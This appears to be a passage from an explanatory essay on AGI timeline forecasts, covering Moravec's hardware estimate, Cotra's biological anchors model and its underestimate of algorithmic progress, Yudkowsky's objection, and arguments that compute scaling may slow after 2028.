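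Moravec's hardware forecast was quite good. At the 2025 price of an H100, $1,000 buys about 4 × 10^13 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a bit under half his target. With a GB300 and 4-bit arithmetic, $1,000 buys more than three times his target, though still far less than Kurzweil's.

Comparing the computing power of chips and brains can only estimate when hardware might be able to run an AGI if someone already had the program. It leaves out the computation developers need to create the program. Chips that cost $1,000 don't do what a person does. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the world's AI chips matched about 15 million brains by January 2026, and there was still no AGI.

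### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that included the cost of training. It was about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model had four inputs:

- the computation needed to train such an AI with the methods of 2020
- how fast better algorithms reduce that amount
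- how fast computation gets cheaper
- how much a developer is willing to spend on one training run

For the first input, Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, which she called biological anchors. One of the lowest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, this is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

*Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* describes the highest anchor as the computation that all animals did over the course of evolution, starting with the first ones that had neurons. It is more than fifteen powers of ten larger than the lowest. The anchors in between assume a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power. They differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance, since training on longer tasks takes more computation.

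We already know that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, because Grok 4 used about 500 times as much, with better methods, and wasn't AGI.

Cotra's model gave a median date in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043.

These dates now seem too late to most forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model to trace the error mainly to algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but they had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and efficiency tripled each year instead.

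Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition to estimate how fast algorithms improve. It found that matching AlexNet's 2012 performance took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't test improvements on a system nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other input.

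Effective computation would take about 22 years to grow by twelve powers of ten if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Most of that change came from algorithms, not hardware.

Alexander also reviewed the criticisms people made at the time. Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly assumed Moore's law would continue, in which case computers would eventually be powerful enough for almost anything. He also noted, almost in passing, that the estimate of algorithmic progress had little evidence behind it, and this turned out to be the bigger problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for growth rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than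 a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now treat as typical.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't use the brain's computation to estimate how much AGI needs, or when it will arrive. He compared such an estimate to predicting that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, which is about what a brain uses. He also expected new ideas to change what AGI requires in ways that a smooth curve for algorithmic efficiency couldn't capture.

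So far, progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected. Alexander notes that more computation has kept improving models fairly predictably, and he doesn't count the reasoning models of 2024 as the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come well before the 2050s, because researchers would look for a better approach if the current one was too slow. Most forecasters now also expect AGI well before the 2050s, though for a different reason.

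His point about the brain still holds, because a smooth curve shows that more computation helps but not how much is enough. Alexander thinks the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, leaving a plausible average, but he can't tell whether that was due to good method or luck. Nobody can check the average until AGI exists.

### Will growth slow after 2028?

Even a good estimate of current growth can mislead if growth is about to slow, as Nesov argued it would in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was on course to grow 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance accounted for only 1.4-fold a year, and the rest came from spending. Such a system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and he expected one to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that pace it would cost about $140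 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI became far more useful by then.

If budgets stopped growing at $140 billion, computing power would then grow only 1.4-fold a year, through better price-performance. It would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov also expected text to run short. Some efficient designs would need about 1,400 trillion tokens for a training run of that size, while Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion. Developers can reuse text, but each repetition helps less.

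Several readers disagreed about how sharp the slowdown would be. One estimated growth from chip supply instead of budgets. If factories produced 1.3 times as much chip area each year, and each square millimetre did 1.2 times as much work, computing power would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov agreed this was plausible, because AI companies would slowly get richer even without a breakthrough. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold gain would come around 2045.

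Another reader expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, but Nesov calculated that this would bring the date forward by at most 2.8 years. A third reader thought Nesov was too optimistic, because chipmakers fund research from their sales, so price-performance might almost stop improving if spending on chips levelled off. That would make the slowdown worse, although research funded by today's boom may take years to reach the market.

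Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a second reason to expect a slowdown, which is that larger computing projects take longer to complete. Buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data center one or two years, and building an advanced chip factory four or five. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time before investors learn whether it paid off. OpenAI's computing stock was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or about 2035 after allowing for longer lead times. But xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, so determined companies can sometimes shorten lead times.

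Spending at Anthropic and OpenAI had not slowed by late 2026, but it was getting harder to finance. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to fund further spending growth from higher revenue, savings, or money from lenders and investors. Nesov could therefore still be right about spending.

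It is less clear how much this would slow AI. Nesov estimated that the best hardware of 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but most of that year's Claude models used less than a fortieth of that, so their progress evidently didn't depend on the largest possible training runs. If hardware grew 1.55-fold a year and algorithms still improved sixfold, a thousandfold gain in effective computation would take 3.1 years. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, it would take 6.1 years. One reader guessed that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half.

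### Why cheap computing doesn't make AGI near

All these arguments are about how fast computing power grows. When AGI arrives depends even more on how much additional computation it needs, and estimates of that differ by many powers of ten.

| Gain needed in effective computation | At 15-fold a year | At 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 months | 7 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.6 years | 20.5 years |
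| 10^12-fold | 10 years | 82 years |

If current models are almost good enough, AGI could arrive within a decade even if cheaper chips were the only thing still improving. If AGI needs a trillion times more computation, reaching that amount would take ten years even at today's rapid rate of growth, which is unlikely to last.

AGI may also need something that more computation can't supply with today's methods, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job. The wait would then depend on how soon someone finds it. Cheap computing would let researchers run more experiments, but nobody can predict from the price of an experiment how many they will need. Cheap computing therefore doesn't by itself show that AGI is near.
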